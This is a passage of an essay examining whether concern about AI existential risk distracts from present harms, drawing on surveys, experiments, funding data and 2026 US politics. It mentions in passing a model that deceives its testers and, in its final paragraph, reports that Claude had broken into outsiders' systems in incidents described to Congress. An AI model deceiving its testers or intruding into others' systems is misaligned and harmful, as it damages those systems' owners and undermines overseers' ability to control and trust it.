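Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws about future systems. If it does these things, the argument goes, it distracts people from present harms.

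Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text and images) grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of superintelligence. AI executives are prominent in the debate about risk, but executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills about deepfakes (fake but realistic pictures, video or sound) and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

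Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The paper is therefore not a neutral verdict, but readers can check its examples.

The paper also dismisses the effect on investment too quickly. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what superintelligence might do in the wrong hands. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. So fear of superintelligence helped to create two of the leading companies trying to build it, which supports the *Nature* editors' complaint about racing. But racing is a different problem from distraction, because it could make both present and future harms worse without anybody paying less attention to either.

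### An experiment with headlines

In the most direct test of the second premise, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

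One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated the harms and benefits of AI. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

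| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would have looked true by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

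The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Most of the numbers in the other three rows also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

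This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants saw five headlines once and rated the harms immediately, and rating one harm highly did not limit how highly they could rate another. A senator, by contrast, has limited time, and an afternoon spent on extinction is unavailable for other work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

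Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention enough to crowd out much else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for groups that want stronger rules on AI, using a sample of 1,063 people. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

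### Grants, meetings and front pages

Floridi's broad version of the charge, that talk of superintelligence distracts from problems such as poverty and the lack of clean water, is the hardest to support with figures. Rich countries gave about $220 billion in foreign aid in 2023, and a billion dollars for research on superintelligence would have equaled less than 0.5% of that. Few governments would spend more on sanitation if philosophers stopped discussing superintelligence. But a donor such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does face a trade-off, because it funds both AI safety research and malaria prevention.

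The narrower version is more plausible, because the same foundations, committees and reporters often handle both kinds of AI risk. The funding evidence mostly goes against it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after a spring of heavy news coverage of extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. That November ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Groups doing this work might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they did not suffer the sudden loss of money that the critics' warnings suggested.

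The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 provides some evidence that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those problems, which is a reasonable division of labour only if they do deal with them.

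Bender and Hanna's own example gives their argument less support. The forum at which Schumer asked about doom was the eighth of nine, and earlier ones dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress passed no general AI law after any of them. In 2025 it did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. *The AI Con* describes high school students using apps to make such pictures of their classmates. Williams sued Detroit, and the lawyers and police officers who worked out the settlement didn't need the attention of anyone at Schumer's forum. In that 2024 settlement, the city agreed to stop its police from arresting people based on a face-recognition match alone.

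Hoes and Gilardi, citing research on British newspaper headlines, report that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. This shows that the theme was popular, but not what those stories replaced, which could have been articles about biased software or about subjects unrelated to AI.

Nearly all of these figures come from America and Britain, so they are a poor guide to the version of the charge made from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' talk of existential risk attracts investment to the digital economy while other people bear the burdens. It mentions misinformation in Kenya, where false stories were already spreading before large language models. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms leaves out much of what matters in the global South. Present harms therefore compete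 with one another for attention too, and a journalist who turns from superintelligence to harms in Detroit still leaves out those in Nairobi.

### American politics in 2026

Americans' concern about AI's present harms and their concern about threats from future AI are both now high. If the two agendas were rivals, one concern should have fallen as the other rose. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't mean they think about it often, since it is easy to express concern to a pollster.

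Candidates in the 2026 midterms talked mostly about more immediate harms from AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Existential risk had not displaced these subjects in politics three and a half years after the extinction statement.

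State legislatures have passed laws on both the most powerful models and present harms. In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the developers of the most powerful models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots, with special protection for children. New York's law on large developers takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the largest developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In July 2026 Illinois passed a similar law, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first to require yearly independent audits. Illinois had banned AI from acting as a therapist a year earlier.

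The two groups also had common opponents. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for up to ten years. The ban would have threatened laws about children's chatbots as well as laws about catastrophic risks, so campaigners for either kind of law had reason to fight it. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

This looks more like cooperation than rivalry, but it can't settle the question. AI became far more capable and more widely used over these years, which by itself would increase both kinds of concern, even if each took attention from the other. The new Congress will be a better test, because its committees have limited days for hearings. If they spend those days on superintelligence and let popular bills on chatbots and electricity prices die, the critics will have the kind of evidence they now lack.

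Concerns about present harms and superintelligence also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-written lies persuade people to refuse a vaccine, a pandemic will kill more of them. Some remedies address both concerns. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps an engineer who has found a biased hiring program as much as one who has found a model that deceives its testers.

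### The charge in reverse

People who dismiss superintelligence also influence what others pay attention to. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that worries about AI usually support each other, and faults critics of existential-risk concerns for often pitting one worry against another.

Some of those critics also had commercial interests. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, who said as Meta's president of global affairs that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. Meta was developing large models, and rules about catastrophic risk might have restricted them. Bender and Hanna are right to ask who profits from a story, but companies could profit from stressing either catastrophic risk or present harms. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more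 than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on large developers. The fund's backers evidently didn't expect laws prompted by fear of catastrophe to help their businesses. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports such laws, and critics suspect that the company would gain from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

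Price, who puts the heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, compares the *Nature* editorial to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that seals in the rockets could fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, managers overruled them, and seven people died. As Price admits, the comparison is unfair in one respect, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has designed a superintelligence. We also have no experiment showing that editorials like this one reduce work on catastrophic risks. That claim needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms.

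Dismissing superintelligence can also hide present harms when the dismissal extends to what machines can already do. Bender and Hanna, in *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, say that chatbots rest on "a parlor trick", because readers imagine a mind behind the words. They use this to give hospitals and governments a useful warning against replacing people with machines that do the job badly. But a bank manager who concluded that the machines can't do anything would be unprepared for one that breaks into her network. By 2026, Claude had broken into outsiders' systems, in the incidents that Anthropic described to Congress. Those break-ins were present harms and also evidence about how well people can control more capable machines.
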